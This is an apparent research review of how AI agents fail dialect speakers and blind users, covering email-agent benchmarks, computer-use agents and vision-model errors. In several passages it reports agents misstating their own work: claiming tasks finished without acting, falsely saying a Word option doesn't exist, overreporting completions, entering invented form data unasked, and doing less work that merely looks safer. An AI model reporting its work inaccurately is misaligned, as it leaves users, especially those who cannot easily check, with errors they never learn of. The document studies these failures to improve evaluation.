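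Unlike EnronQA, which only requires an answer, WorkBench requires the agent to act on a request. In one example, the user asks for all of last week's emails from Kofi about "Staff Roster for Next Week" to be forwarded to Fatima. The agent has to search the inbox, identify email 0249 as the only match, look up Fatima's address and forward the email. Even with standard wording, GPT-4 once found the right email but sent it to an address it had made up.

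Suppose the user writes, "Last week Kofi send email about 'Staff Roster for Next Week', all forward to Fatima." This invented request uses two features of Colloquial Singapore English, an unmarked past tense and an object placed before its verb. The search should still work, because the names and the subject line haven't changed. But the agent has to interpret "send" as what Kofi did and "forward" as the instruction. If it took the whole sentence as a question about Kofi's emails, it might summarise the roster accurately but send Fatima nothing.

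### Fewer wrong actions and less work

If only wrong actions are counted, an agent can look safer just by doing less, since one that forwards no emails can't forward any to the wrong person. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish an agent that has become suitably cautious, and holds back from actions the user didn't ask for, from one that is "quietly doing less of the requested work".

When the WorkBench requests were worded formally, the share of tasks completed correctly fell from 90.7% to 78.5%, and the share with no tool call rose from 0.4% to 12.2%. The share with an unwanted change also fell, from 8.9% to 4.8%, but this is not clear evidence of improved safety because the agent took no action on more tasks. On ToolTalk, formal and indirect wording each cut the share of required calls that the agent made by 10 to 11 percentage points, with no significant change in the rate of wrong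 actions. Indirect wording was the only style with a statistically significant loss on all three benchmarks, the largest being 22 points on ToolTalk.

Safety measures can miss such omissions by design. WorkBench records a side effect only if the agent changes something it shouldn't have. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) classes the remaining failures as "failed-but-harmless", which would include an unsent email. That email's absence does harm if Fatima misses a shift because she never received the roster. Styles and Miller's best agent completed 98% of the full benchmark, but they tested agents only on the benchmark's own wordings.

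Measures of response quality can also miss the omission, because the reply may read well. Farn and Shin describe a user who asks a model to send a message and change her calendar, and the model changes the calendar but does not send the message. In the worst cases, the GPT models of 2023 said they had finished a task without making any tool calls. A judge who reads only the reply would have no reason to mark it down, and the user would not learn of the error until somebody asked why she never wrote.

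However, some of the missing actions in Chen and colleagues' tests may have been failures that a user would notice. An agent that made no tool call may have asked, "Shall I forward these now?" WorkBench allows only one message from the user, so the user couldn't have answered and the agent would have failed anyway. The researchers count tool calls but don't sort the agents' replies, so the share of missing actions that a user would overlook is unknown.

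The formal wordings may also have led agents not to act. The instructions for writing them suggested openings such as "Could you please confirm", which suit a question better than a command. The checking model marked every formal WorkBench request as unchanged in meaning, but an agent might reasonably have read some of them as requests for information.

EnronQA provides firmer evidence of silent errors. Across the original and restyled questions, the researchers examined 237 failures in which the right email never reached the model. The model answered confidently in 176 of them, hedged in 6 and reported that it couldn't find the answer in 55.

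Chen and colleagues don't report omissions or confident wrong answers separately for the dialects. Agents may well leave more of dialect speakers' work undone without telling them, but these results don't establish that. An operator could check for this by counting how often an agent's logs show it reading emails and then neither sending nor changing anything. The count needs no reference answers, although it will include requests from users who only wanted information.

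### Dialect at its densest

The program that wrote the dialect versions used dialect features at the highest density linguists have recorded for each variety. Chen and colleagues call this a deliberate worst case. Most people use only some features of their dialect, and only in some sentences, and many use fewer in an email than in speech, so the losses in the table are not estimates of what a typical Indian or Nigerian user would experience.

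Machine-generated dialect can also contain mistakes. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) inspected African American English produced by related software in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*. Some of it was recognisable, but the software also turned "I" into "She" and "I'm" into "Shems". If Chen and colleagues' versions contain similar errors, part of the loss comes from garbled text.

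It is also unclear how much of the loss is specific to dialect. The ungrammatical versions, which imitate a learner's mistakes rather than any community's dialect, lowered scores on EnronQA by 1.8 points, compared with 3.0 for the dialects. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that dialect does harm beyond isolated errors. But the ungrammatical versions lowered scores more than the dialects did on both ToolTalk (9.3 points against an average of about 7.5) and WorkBench (4.1 against 2.5). The model may do worse with any unfamiliar grammar.

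Real dialect isn't necessarily easier for a model than dialect generated by rules. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) cites evidence that AAVE written by people lowers scores more than AAVE generated by rules. The shopping agent's 11-point gap also arose with real customers.

### Rewriting requests into standard English

Chen and colleagues didn't test any remedies. An obvious remedy is to have a language model rewrite each request in standard English before the agent sees it. Tang and colleagues tried this for the search stage, using 647 health questions that patients had typed to an online doctor service and that software had classed as African American English. GPT-5-mini rewrote the questions, and six search programs searched 112,165 replies for the doctor's original one. A program scored 1 if it ranked that reply first, ½ if second, ⅓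 if third, and so on.

Rewriting helped three of the six programs and made no measurable difference to the others, which already handled the dialect best. The program that gained most had averaged 0.091 lower on these questions than on questions in mainstream English, and rewriting recovered 0.044, about half of that gap. The two sets of questions came from different patients with different complaints, so some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with dialect.

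Most of the dialect loss on EnronQA arose after the search, so a remedy for email agents has to help with reading as well as searching. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) tests a remedy on questions about apps' privacy policies. One language model receives a short description of the user's dialect and translates her question. A second model answers the translated question, and the first then compares the answer with her original question and can send it back for revision.

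With GPT-4o-mini, the largest gap between any two varieties of English fell from 0.093 to 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for standard English also rose, from 0.394 to 0.601, so translation can't explain the whole improvement. In a fairer comparison, GPT-4o-mini given a few worked examples and no translation scored about the same on standard English (0.605) but had a gap of 0.058, so translation and checking probably did help dialect speakers in particular. However, a program generated these dialects too, and undoing its regular changes is probably easier than interpreting a real person. A deployed agent would also have to identify its user's dialect.

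A rewrite can also change what the user asked for. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models converting text between African American and mainstream English routinely lost its meaning and tone. Newer models should do better, but *DialectGen* (2025), which tested rewriting on image requests, describes errors that are easy to overlook. Given "a woman getting help from the dai", the model polished the sentence but left "dai", Indian English for a midwife, unchanged. In other requests, it chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word. If an email agent acted on such a rewrite, its tool call would match the rewritten request but not what the user meant.

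Users who already write standard English could also get worse results. As one control, Chen and colleagues reworded standard English requests into fluent standard English. The reworded requests scored 4.8 points lower on ToolTalk and 2.6 lower on WorkBench, differences that could be due to chance. Shortening the requests lowered the ToolTalk score by a significant 9.0 points, even though the checking model had approved the shorter versions.

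An agent could limit these risks by keeping the user's original words and checking its finished work against them, as Klisura and colleagues' system does with answers. It could also show the user the rewrite before acting, but she would then have to check it every time, a step that users whose wording the agent handles well would never need.

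## Blind people using agents that operate a computer

Checking an agent's work is especially slow for someone who can't see the screen. Blind people usually work with a screen reader, keyboard-controlled software that reads the screen aloud or shows it in braille, one item at a time. A computer-use agent can operate the same programs for them, reading the screen, clicking and typing until it judges the task done. To change a document's margins, a blind user could type one sentence instead of searching menus item by item.

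In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week. In follow-up sessions, they took 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 seconds with only a screen reader. They completed only 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, but all four said the agent made the web more accessible to them.

Following what an agent does usually requires sight, however. A sighted user can see the pointer heading for the wrong button and stop the agent. OpenAI's Operator showed its work as streamed pictures of a remote browser, which a screen reader can't read. Blind participants in a later test by Peng and colleagues found its results hard to verify. Perplexity's Comet browser draws a coloured animation around the page while its agent works. In *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) watched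 a low-vision engineer use Comet by voice. During one long wait, the browser made no sound that could have told a blind user the agent was still working, but the engineer knew it was because he could just make out the animation.

### Sixty tasks for people and an agent

For *A11y-CUA Dataset*, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows, such as putting a frying pan in an online shopping cart or making a chart in Excel. The researchers then gave the tasks to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It attempted them with a mouse and keyboard, with the keyboard alone, and with the screen magnified to 150% so it saw only part of the display at a time.

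| | Tasks completed (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 99 | 92 |
| Blind and low-vision people | 85 | 211 |
| Agent, mouse and keyboard | 78 | 325 |
| Agent, keyboard only | 42 | 651 |
| Agent, magnified screen | 28 | 1,072 |

The blind and low-vision participants never used the mouse. They averaged 179 keyboard actions per task, and about 72% of their keystrokes only moved them around the screen. All of them worked over a remote connection, whereas five of the sighted participants sat at the laptop, so the difference in time between the two groups may be slightly exaggerated. All eight blind and low-vision participants failed one task, which required recording a selected area of the screen. The sighted participants selected the area by dragging the mouse, but doing it without a mouse takes unfamiliar keyboard shortcuts. An agent could help most with tasks like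 this one. Across all the tasks, however, the agent completed fewer than the blind and low-vision participants did and took about 50% longer.

The paper calls the keyboard-only runs the screen-reader condition, but the agent didn't use a screen reader as a blind person does. Although a screen reader called NVDA was running, the agent worked from screenshots and couldn't use NVDA's speech or the structured description of the screen that the speech is based on. The fall from 78.33% to 41.67% therefore doesn't measure a gap between sighted and blind users. Nobody was using the agent in these runs, and a blind person could choose the version with the mouse.

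The fall is better understood as a rough estimate of how much performance an agent would lose by working in steps that a screen-reader user could follow and take over. The estimate may be too high, because the agent might have avoided some errors if it had had access to the screen reader's output. For example, after a dialog opened, the keyboard-only agent often kept typing into the wrong window, while the blind participants routinely checked which window they were in. The agent completed nine of the twelve tasks that involved system settings and files, but only two of the twelve that combined several applications and one of the twelve that involved audio or video.

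With the magnified screen, the agent lost track of controls just outside its view and couldn't work out which way to move. The agent's exact score is doubtful because the paper repeatedly gives 28.33%, or 17 successful tasks, but its breakdown by category includes only two.

In all three set-ups, the agent often completed every step except the last. It chose to export a document as a PDF but didn't press "Save", or changed a setting without pressing "Apply". The blind participants, by contrast, did what Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call "verify-before-commit". They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking, sometimes repeated an action to make sure it had worked, and listened for words like "Saved" or "Submitted". This slowed them down but prevented mistakes. When the agent does the work, the user has to check it afterwards.

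### Three weeks of everyday commands

The 60 tasks came with detailed instructions, including the folder that held each file. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents handle requests that blind people make in their own words. Eight blind people used an agent on their own Windows computers for three weeks and issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom.

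Because existing agents were hard to use without sight, the researchers built a screen-reader-friendly prototype called OLLA. The user opens it with a keyboard shortcut and enters a command. OLLA then sends a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5, a screenshot and a list of the controls that Windows makes available to assistive software. The model replies with one action, such as clicking a named button. OLLA performs the action, gives the user audio feedback and sends the model the new state of the screen. This repeats until the model responds that the task is done.

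Four annotators used the recordings to judge the results. GPT-5 fully carried out 661 commands (52.5%), partly completed 431 (34.3%) and failed at 166 (13.2%). It did best in Calculator, where 65% of commands succeeded, and worst in the note-taking program OneNote, with 35%. In OneNote, it sometimes followed procedures for Word.

In the partly completed tasks, the agent had done 68% of the necessary steps on average. This figure makes the results sound better than they were, because a partly completed task leaves the document changed and the user has to find out which changes are missing. An outright failure may leave the document as it was.

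No sighted people took part, so the 52.5% doesn't show that the agent worked less well for blind users than for sighted ones. GPT-5 received the command and the state of the screen, not a description of the user, so it would probably have done about as well if a sighted person had entered the same command in the same document. Sighted people might have worded their commands differently, for instance by naming a button they could see. But the larger difference probably comes afterwards, when users have to find out which commands went wrong.

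Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to GPT-5, with 48.5%, and the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6's predecessor had completed 78% of Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' tasks. The two experiments used different software to run the agent, so it isn't clear how much of the gap between 78% and 48.5% comes from the commands. Still, developers can't assume that a score on carefully written tasks will hold for the requests people make at home.

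### Three errors and how to find them

One command asked the agent to change the font to Arial and the size to 14. In some attempts, the agent changed the font but not the size. It dropped a requirement like this in 89 of the 431 partly completed commands. Listening to the document again wouldn't reveal the wrong size, because a screen reader normally speaks the same words whatever their size. The user would have to move to the text and have the screen reader announce its formatting, and in a long document she would have to do this in several places. A sighted user might overlook the error too, but she could check the size by glancing at Word's toolbar.

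When asked to save a file as a PDF, the agent opened the export page and selected PDF but never pressed the final "Save" button. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues had seen the same omission. To catch it immediately, the user would have to explore the current window and realise that the export page was still open. If she checked later, she would have to look for the PDF in its folder and open it. If the folder already contained an older PDF with the same name, she would also have to check the file's date or read the passage she had changed, or she might send somebody the old version.

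The third error concerned custom margins in Word. The agent didn't find the setting, which is in a dialog that opens from the Margins menu, and reported that no such option existed. The user would know that her margins hadn't changed, but to discover that the explanation was false, she would have to doubt the agent and go through the menu herself until she reached "Custom Margins", which is the search she had wanted to avoid. A blind user who believed the agent might never look for the option again, whereas a sighted user might notice it the next time she opened the menu.

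Participants in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), another study of blind computer users, described how laborious such checks are. To test instructions from an AI system, they had to carry out each step, listen to the screen reader and often go back to make sure nothing else had changed. Tasks that take a sighted person seconds could take them minutes. One participant repeated the steps for changing a screen-reader setting two or three times before concluding that the advice was wrong.

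A check can also fail because the screen reader and the agent are missing the same information. Both depend on the names that developers give to buttons and fields. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined a collection of Android screens from 2024 that developers use to train and test agents. Only 57% of the elements that needed a description had one. For text fields, checkboxes and other input controls, the figure was 27%, or 31% if hint text counts as a name. Some of the undescribed images may be decorative and need no name. An agent that also receives screenshots can often guess what an unnamed field is for. But if it guesses wrong and puts a blind user's phone number where her postcode belongs, she may hear only that there is a field and not learn of the mistake.

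Kodandaram and colleagues don't report how many errors the participants noticed. Participants could fill in a short survey after each command, so comparing their answers with the annotators' judgements might give an estimate.

In Peng and colleagues' week-long trial, the agent reported completing 484 of 576 feasible requests but completed only 189 correctly. If users noticed that the other 92 were unfinished, 24% of the agent's 387 errors were visible. Those errors include 182 requests that left something open, such as an order for the cheapest sparkling water when several flavours cost the same. The agent picked one option without mentioning the others, and in nearly all the cases that came up in interviews, participants hadn't known they had a choice. Without these requests, 45% of the errors were visible, close to the share in Advani's airline and retail tasks. The agent ran on GPT-4-era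 models, and newer ones may report their failures more accurately.

### Explanations and confirmations

Participants in the diary study wanted the agent to describe the relevant parts of an unfamiliar window before acting, so that they could decide whether to do the task themselves. Before any action that was hard to undo, such as deleting a file, they wanted it to explain its plan and wait for approval. "I want it to ask me before clicking something important," one of them said. Not all of them wanted the agent to take over whole tasks. Some wanted help only when they got stuck, and others wanted to learn the steps for next time.

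Colazzo and Anzillotti's session with Comet shows why. The agent entered invented data in a form on a public administration website without asking the engineer to confirm it. On a shopping site, it chose a product option for him without telling him there were others.

Confirmation would have helped with only one of the three errors above. If the agent had announced that it was about to change the font to Arial, an attentive user could have noticed that it hadn't mentioned the size. But a user who approved the PDF export would still have had no PDF, because the agent went wrong after she would have approved it. The false report about margins involved no change for her to approve. To catch errors like these, she needs to be able to check the result.

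Peng and colleagues built an agent, also called Morae, that offers both. It pauses when a request leaves a choice open, lists the options in a form a screen reader can read, and plays distinct sounds for clicking, typing and finishing. Afterwards, the user can have a second model check the result on the screen, although she may be unable to tell when that model is wrong too. Ten blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with each of three agents. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the agent from the week-long trial.

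With its pauses, Morae took participants 129 seconds per task, compared with 87 for Operator. In a separate test without users, Morae missed 30% of the points where it should have paused, and 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment. On tasks that needed no pause, it succeeded less often than Operator (45% against 56%). One participant said they were comfortable letting the agent proceed alone but thought others might want more frequent pauses, and suggested letting each user choose.

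### Tasks that users kept for themselves

Some participants in the diary study didn't use the agent for anything involving banking, passwords or personal documents. Others gave up on a type of task after repeated failures. When the agent had trouble with advanced formatting in Word, for instance, some participants stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote. The 52.5% success rate therefore covers only the tasks participants chose to attempt.

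If people stop delegating the tasks that an agent does badly, its measured success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved. Suppose a user delegates 80 tasks and the agent completes 42 of them, or 52.5%. She wanted to delegate another 20 but didn't, because the agent had often failed at similar tasks. If it would have completed four of those, its success rate on all 100 tasks would be 46%. The banking tasks are different, because participants avoided them for fear of the consequences, and nobody knows how well the agent would have done them.

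The researchers' counting method could also have lowered the rate. They asked participants to issue at least ten commands a day, and the 1,258 commands covered only 304 distinct tasks, partly because people repeated or reworded requests. If a user succeeded on her third try, she got what she wanted, but the agent scored 33%. To judge how useful the agent was, a developer would need to count abandoned tasks and repeated attempts as well as successful commands.

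The participants named screen-reader settings among the tedious jobs they would like to delegate. But in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, blind users described AI advice about accessibility settings as risky because a damaged set-up is so hard to restore. If an agent changed the wrong setting and the screen reader stopped speaking, the user would know at once that something had gone wrong. But she would have lost her usual way of finding out what, and might need a sighted person to fix it.

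### Newer models

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are from 2025, and current models would probably complete many more of these tasks. A test from August 2026 offers only limited evidence of progress. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) introduced a set of web tasks in which an agent must explain each step in terms a blind user could follow. In some tasks, it must also stop for approval before an important action, such as submitting a payment.

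Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 11 of 25 tasks (44%), one more than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its explanations scored slightly higher, at 0.74 versus 0.68. No blind people took part, and the models received a text description of each page but no picture of it. Each task accepts only one sequence of actions, so an agent that found another valid route would fail. The score may therefore be well below what the same model could achieve in an ordinary browser.

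A more reliable agent would make fewer errors, but it could also make checking seem less worthwhile. Suppose a check takes a blind user two minutes and a sighted user ten seconds. If the agent gets 52.5% of tasks right, as GPT-5 did, the blind user finds an error about every four minutes of checking. At 95%, finding an error takes her about 40 minutes, compared with a little over three for the sighted user. The blind user might reasonably stop checking routine tasks, while the sighted user kept glancing at the screen. Up to one in twenty of the blind user's routine tasks could then go wrong without her noticing, which could be more uncaught errors than when the agent was worse and she checked everything.

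To measure this gap, researchers would have to give blind and sighted people the same agent and the same tasks, then record which errors each group noticed and how long the checks took. Planting a fixed set of errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with programmers, would give both groups the same ones to find. The unsaved PDF, the missing font size and the false report about margins would be good errors to plant.

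## How blind people check what a vision model tells them

A blind person can photograph a tin and have a vision model tell her what it is. She can check the answer by feeling the tin, shaking it or photographing it again. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how many errors people catch this way. They sent a phone with a recognition app to the homes of twelve blind and low-vision people, along with 15 groceries that included Coca-Cola, Diet Coke, diced tomatoes, chicken broth and two flavours of sparkling water. Participants picked up an item, photographed it and heard a label. If the app's confidence was low, it answered "Don't know" and they tried again. Once they had a label, they judged whether it was right and rated how sure they were. Everyone went through the items twice.

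About a quarter of the labels were wrong, and participants caught 49% of the wrong ones on average. Over 30 labels, the average participant accepted 3.7 wrong labels and rejected 3.2 wrong ones and 0.8 correct ones. Broth mislabelled as diced tomatoes was easy to catch because broth is more liquid, but Coca-Cola and Diet Coke feel the same. One participant noticed an error only because the app had labelled both flavours of water as apricot.

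Participants were certain or very certain about 84% of the wrong labels they accepted and 90% of the right ones. Eight of the twelve said that errors weren't hard to identify. Participants didn't get better at catching errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, which wasn't a significant difference, although they decided faster in the second round.

The 49% is a rough figure, because each person met only about seven errors and individual rates varied widely. People would probably catch fewer errors in daily life, because these participants had heard the list of 15 items beforehand and had to judge every label. When describing the apps they normally used, participants most often said they never checked the results. "If it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it," one said. The study's recogniser was a small model that makes more mistakes than a current app would,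 but a better app wouldn't make Diet Coke any easier to identify by touch.

A two-week trial with a newer model found a similar mixture of errors and trust. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The app answered 22.2% of their questions wrongly and declined to answer 10.8%. If people noticed only the refusals, they missed about two-thirds of the app's failures. Participants still rated its trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. The app's first description of each photograph was usually accurate, which may have led people to trust the less reliable answers that followed. When people asked about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained an error, such as a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose of 200mg instead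 of 100mg.

### Blurred and badly framed photographs

A blind person photographing a product can't see in the camera preview that her thumb covers half the label. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such flaws affect vision models' descriptions, using 1,859 photographs that blind people took of household products. Four models described each product, and the researchers counted a description as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right.

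| Correct descriptions (%) | No flaws | One flaw | Several flaws | All flawed photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5 | 82.8 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7 | 78.7 | 66.9 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1 | 55.7 | 36.1 | 44.1 |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8 | 48.3 | 27.8 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1, the best of the four, failed on 1.5% of the clear photographs and 25.1% of the flawed ones. Blur reduced accuracy the most, followed by bad framing and then rotation. More than half of the flawed photographs had several flaws.

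Garg and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least three of five sighted crowdworkers had been able to describe it and their own team agreed on what the product was. This excluded the worst photographs, on which the models would presumably have done worse. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may read blurred labels better.

Some of these failures wouldn't mislead anyone. "Beans" counts as wrong for a tin of kidney beans, but a user who wants to know the kind of beans will notice that it's missing from the answer. The same researchers surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, and missing details like this were the most frequent complaint. Other errors were much harder to notice. One respondent's app identified tinned pears as peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, so an app that identified peaches as pears could have put him in danger.

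Flawed photographs make errors more common for the people who have the most trouble catching them, and both problems raise the rate of uncaught errors described at the start.

### What each check costs

The simplest check is to take another photograph. A participant in Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, takes three or four from different angles and says, "If it says 'bottle' three times, then I believe it." This helps if one photograph was blurred, but not if the model confuses the same two products every time. Retaking photographs also takes time. Most people in Garg and colleagues' survey needed two or three photographs to get the information they wanted, and about two thirds needed at least two minutes.

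Asking follow-up questions also takes time. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 418 exchanges between eleven blind people and Be My AI, a popular app that describes photographs. The typical exchange took three turns and the longest 21, partly because people had to retake pictures. Users had to listen to answers more than ten times as long as what they typed.

Some people check one app's answer with a second app. One of the 26 people interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* (2024) photographed a room with two apps. Where one reported a clock, the other reported a hat. The disagreement showed that at least one app was wrong, but not which. A barcode is better evidence, because the database entry behind it doesn't depend on how the packet looks in a photograph. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants scans the barcode first and then checks whether the description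 matches. But the user has to find the barcode by feel. Another person interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* described spending about six minutes looking for one on a drink from a Mexican shop, then learning that the app didn't recognize the product.

Checking by touch or hearing is quick and private. One interviewee can tell some tinned vegetables apart by shaking them, and another knew from the cellophane that an item described as an ice lolly was corn on the cob. But people can't check an expiry date or the strength of a tablet this way.

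Checking a description against background knowledge takes just as little effort. One interviewee knew a bar and what it sold, and so noticed that Be My AI's description included made-up tequila brands. Another used the app to read the extension number of a work phone, rang it as a test and reached the school counsellor. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that checking was easiest when participants already knew something about the content. People often photograph a thing because they don't know what it is, so they tend to lack the knowledge for this check when they most need it.

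A sighted helper can check nearly anything on a label, but the user has to find one and let them see the item. In the survey, 54% of respondents mostly relied on people when safety mattered most, while 56% mostly relied on AI alone when personal privacy mattered most. Both safety and privacy matter with a pregnancy test. One respondent's app identified such a test as a pen, and asking someone to correct it would mean telling them about the test. More than half of respondents rarely or never asked a sighted person to check what an app had told them about a product.

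Designers can sometimes build an easier check into the tool. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) put a map on a laptop's trackpad, which vibrates when the user's finger reaches a building. If the spoken assistant tells her that the theatre is to the north-east, she can move her finger that way to check, without a helper or second device. However, the assistant answers from the same map data, so checking by touch would not reveal a mistake in the data.

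Few of these checks work on an agent that has already acted. A user can photograph a tin again to check what the model told her, but as Sakib and colleagues point out, she can't check an agent's scheduling decision by taking more photographs.

### Blaming the photograph

When people do notice a wrong answer, they often think they caused it. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants said "It's garbage in, garbage out," and blamed poor lighting and holding the phone too close or too far away. The researchers call this a "self-blame bias". They interviewed only six people, but someone interviewed for *Misfitting With AI* also wondered whether the mistakes came from "my picture taking skills".

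These users are partly right, since GPT-4.1 failed far more often when photographs were flawed. But sighted people could identify the products in the same photographs, and a model that can't read a label could say so. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judging AI answers to blind people's questions, treats a definitive answer to a blurred or ambiguous image as a failure in itself. By that standard, the developer is responsible for a confident wrong answer even if the user is responsible for the blur.

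Self-blame hides errors from developers because a user who thinks her photograph was bad will take another instead of complaining. If the second answer is right, she looks like a satisfied customer to the company. Users who suspect the model may find complaining too much trouble. One interviewee described having to find the feedback form and get out a Bluetooth keyboard, and wanted to be paid for the effort. Another said that a request for feedback after every scan "would drive me crazy". A third asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was actually a white cane, and the app repeated that it was a hiking pole.

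Complaints are therefore a poor measure of how often these apps fail, though no one in these studies counted unreported errors. A developer could look for cases where a user photographs the same item twice and gets two different names. That would find some errors without relying on complaints, but the developer would have to keep photographs that may show people's homes and medicines.

More specific feedback on photographs would help users tell whether a mistake was theirs or the app's. In Garg and colleagues' survey, only six of 86 people were very or extremely confident that they knew why an app had rejected a photograph. One respondent said it was hard to tell whether the problem was lighting, placement or angle. If an app reported that the left half of the label was out of the frame, the user would know what to fix. If it reported that the photograph was clear and then named the wrong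 product, she would know that the mistake wasn't hers.

### Nine descriptions instead of one

People compare apps by hand to find disagreements, and software can do this comparison for them. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) tested this in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* with 15 blind and low-vision people and nine images that are difficult for models to describe, such as a blurred photograph, a map full of figures and a picture of an outfit. Three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described every image three times.

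Each participant got a single description for three of the images and a list of all nine descriptions for another three. For the rest, she got a summary of where the models' descriptions agreed and differed, together with a merged description containing passages like "a marble or glass or wood top". She had up to four minutes per image to point out claims that seemed wrong, speculative or a matter of opinion, and then rated how reliable the description was.

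| | One description | List of nine | Summary and merged description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged nearly five times as many claims with the summary as with a single description, and a smaller share of the flagged claims was sound. With one description, they could judge it by little except its tone and detail. One participant found the description of a bar chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although its number of factual errors was among the highest in the test. With several descriptions, the models differed on at least 94% of the flagged claims.

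The fivefold increase overstates how much better people became at catching errors, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. The test also can't show whether people would keep looking for disagreements when nobody had asked them to. Lower trust was reasonable for these images because Chen, Iyer and Pavel had chosen difficult ones, but it could be a drawback with an ordinary, clear photograph. Participants sometimes doubted a correct detail just because only one model had mentioned it.

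Reading takes effort too, especially with a screen reader. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list contained too much information. Eleven liked the summary best, and one of them said she felt "pretty secure" about anything all the models agreed on.

That security is misplaced when the models make the same mistake. If GPT-4.1 and Gemini failed independently on Garg and colleagues' flawed photographs, both would fail on about 7% of them. If Gemini failed on every photograph that GPT-4.1 failed on, the figure would be 25%. The real figure is probably in between, because blur, bad framing and rotation made all four models worse, and the paper opens with six photographs that none of them described correctly. When both models fail, they can still give different wrong answers, which would alert the user. But if half a label is out of the frame, both may well guess the same popular brand, and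 the summary would then list the error under "agreements".

Describing several photographs would protect against blur better than describing the same one nine times, and scanning a barcode doesn't depend on the models. Chen, Iyer and Pavel also suggest using disagreement between models to supervise agents that operate a computer. For example, several models would each work out how to fill in a travel claim, and the user would review only the steps on which they differed before the claim was submitted. The user would still miss any step that all the models got wrong.

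### Accessibility alignment

The remedies so far help users check an agent's answers. In *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should also change the agent's objectives. They define an agent as accessibility-aligned when its objectives, behaviour and evaluation are compatible with the "abilities, constraints, and lived experiences" of blind and visually impaired users. They argue that most agents are built for people who can check an answer at a glance and recover easily from a mistake. For people who can't, they say an agent should "minimize worst-case risk rather than optimizing only for average-case helpfulness".

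For an agent that reads medicine labels, developers would treat the dose, frequency, warnings and interactions with other medicines as critical fields. If the photograph is blurred or two readings of the dose conflict, the agent should ask for another photograph, and if that fails, send the user to a pharmacist. Developers would measure how often the agent invents a critical detail, and whether it declines to answer when it should and only then, instead of judging it by the share of characters it reads correctly.

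Hu and colleagues reject the view that more capable general-purpose agents will solve the problem by themselves. Their main evidence is a collection of 778 tasks from 417 publications, which shows what researchers think blind people need help with. It doesn't record agents attempting those tasks, so it can't show how often capable agents fail at them. Capability matters, since GPT-4.1 failed on 25% of the flawed photographs and Molmo on 64%. But a more accurate model doesn't give users a new way to recognise its remaining errors, and even a few errors may be too many when the user is checking a dose of medicine.

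Taken literally, minimising worst-case risk would stop an agent from doing almost anything, because nearly every answer could be wrong in some harmful way. Hu and colleagues evidently mean something milder, since they also count unnecessary questions in low-risk tasks as a failure. A simple rule shows where the line might be. The agent should stop and check if

p × (1 − d) × C > c

Here p is the chance that the model's answer is wrong, d is the chance that the user would catch the error without the check, C is the loss from an uncaught error, and c is the burden of the check. The rule assumes that the check always finds the error.

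Suppose an agent is wrong 10% of the time, a blind user notices half of its errors, and a check takes her two minutes. If opening the wrong tin of soup would waste 15 minutes, the expected loss is 45 seconds, which is less than the check takes, so the agent should answer without checking. If she would give up ten hours to avoid taking the wrong dose, the expected loss is 30 minutes and the agent should check. A sighted user might notice 95% of the errors and need five seconds for a check. The blind user's expected loss from the same mistake is ten times as large, but each check takes her 24 times as long. These numbers are invented, but they show that poor detection isn't a reason to check everything. An agent for blind users should check where an error would be serious, and its designers should make those checks quick.

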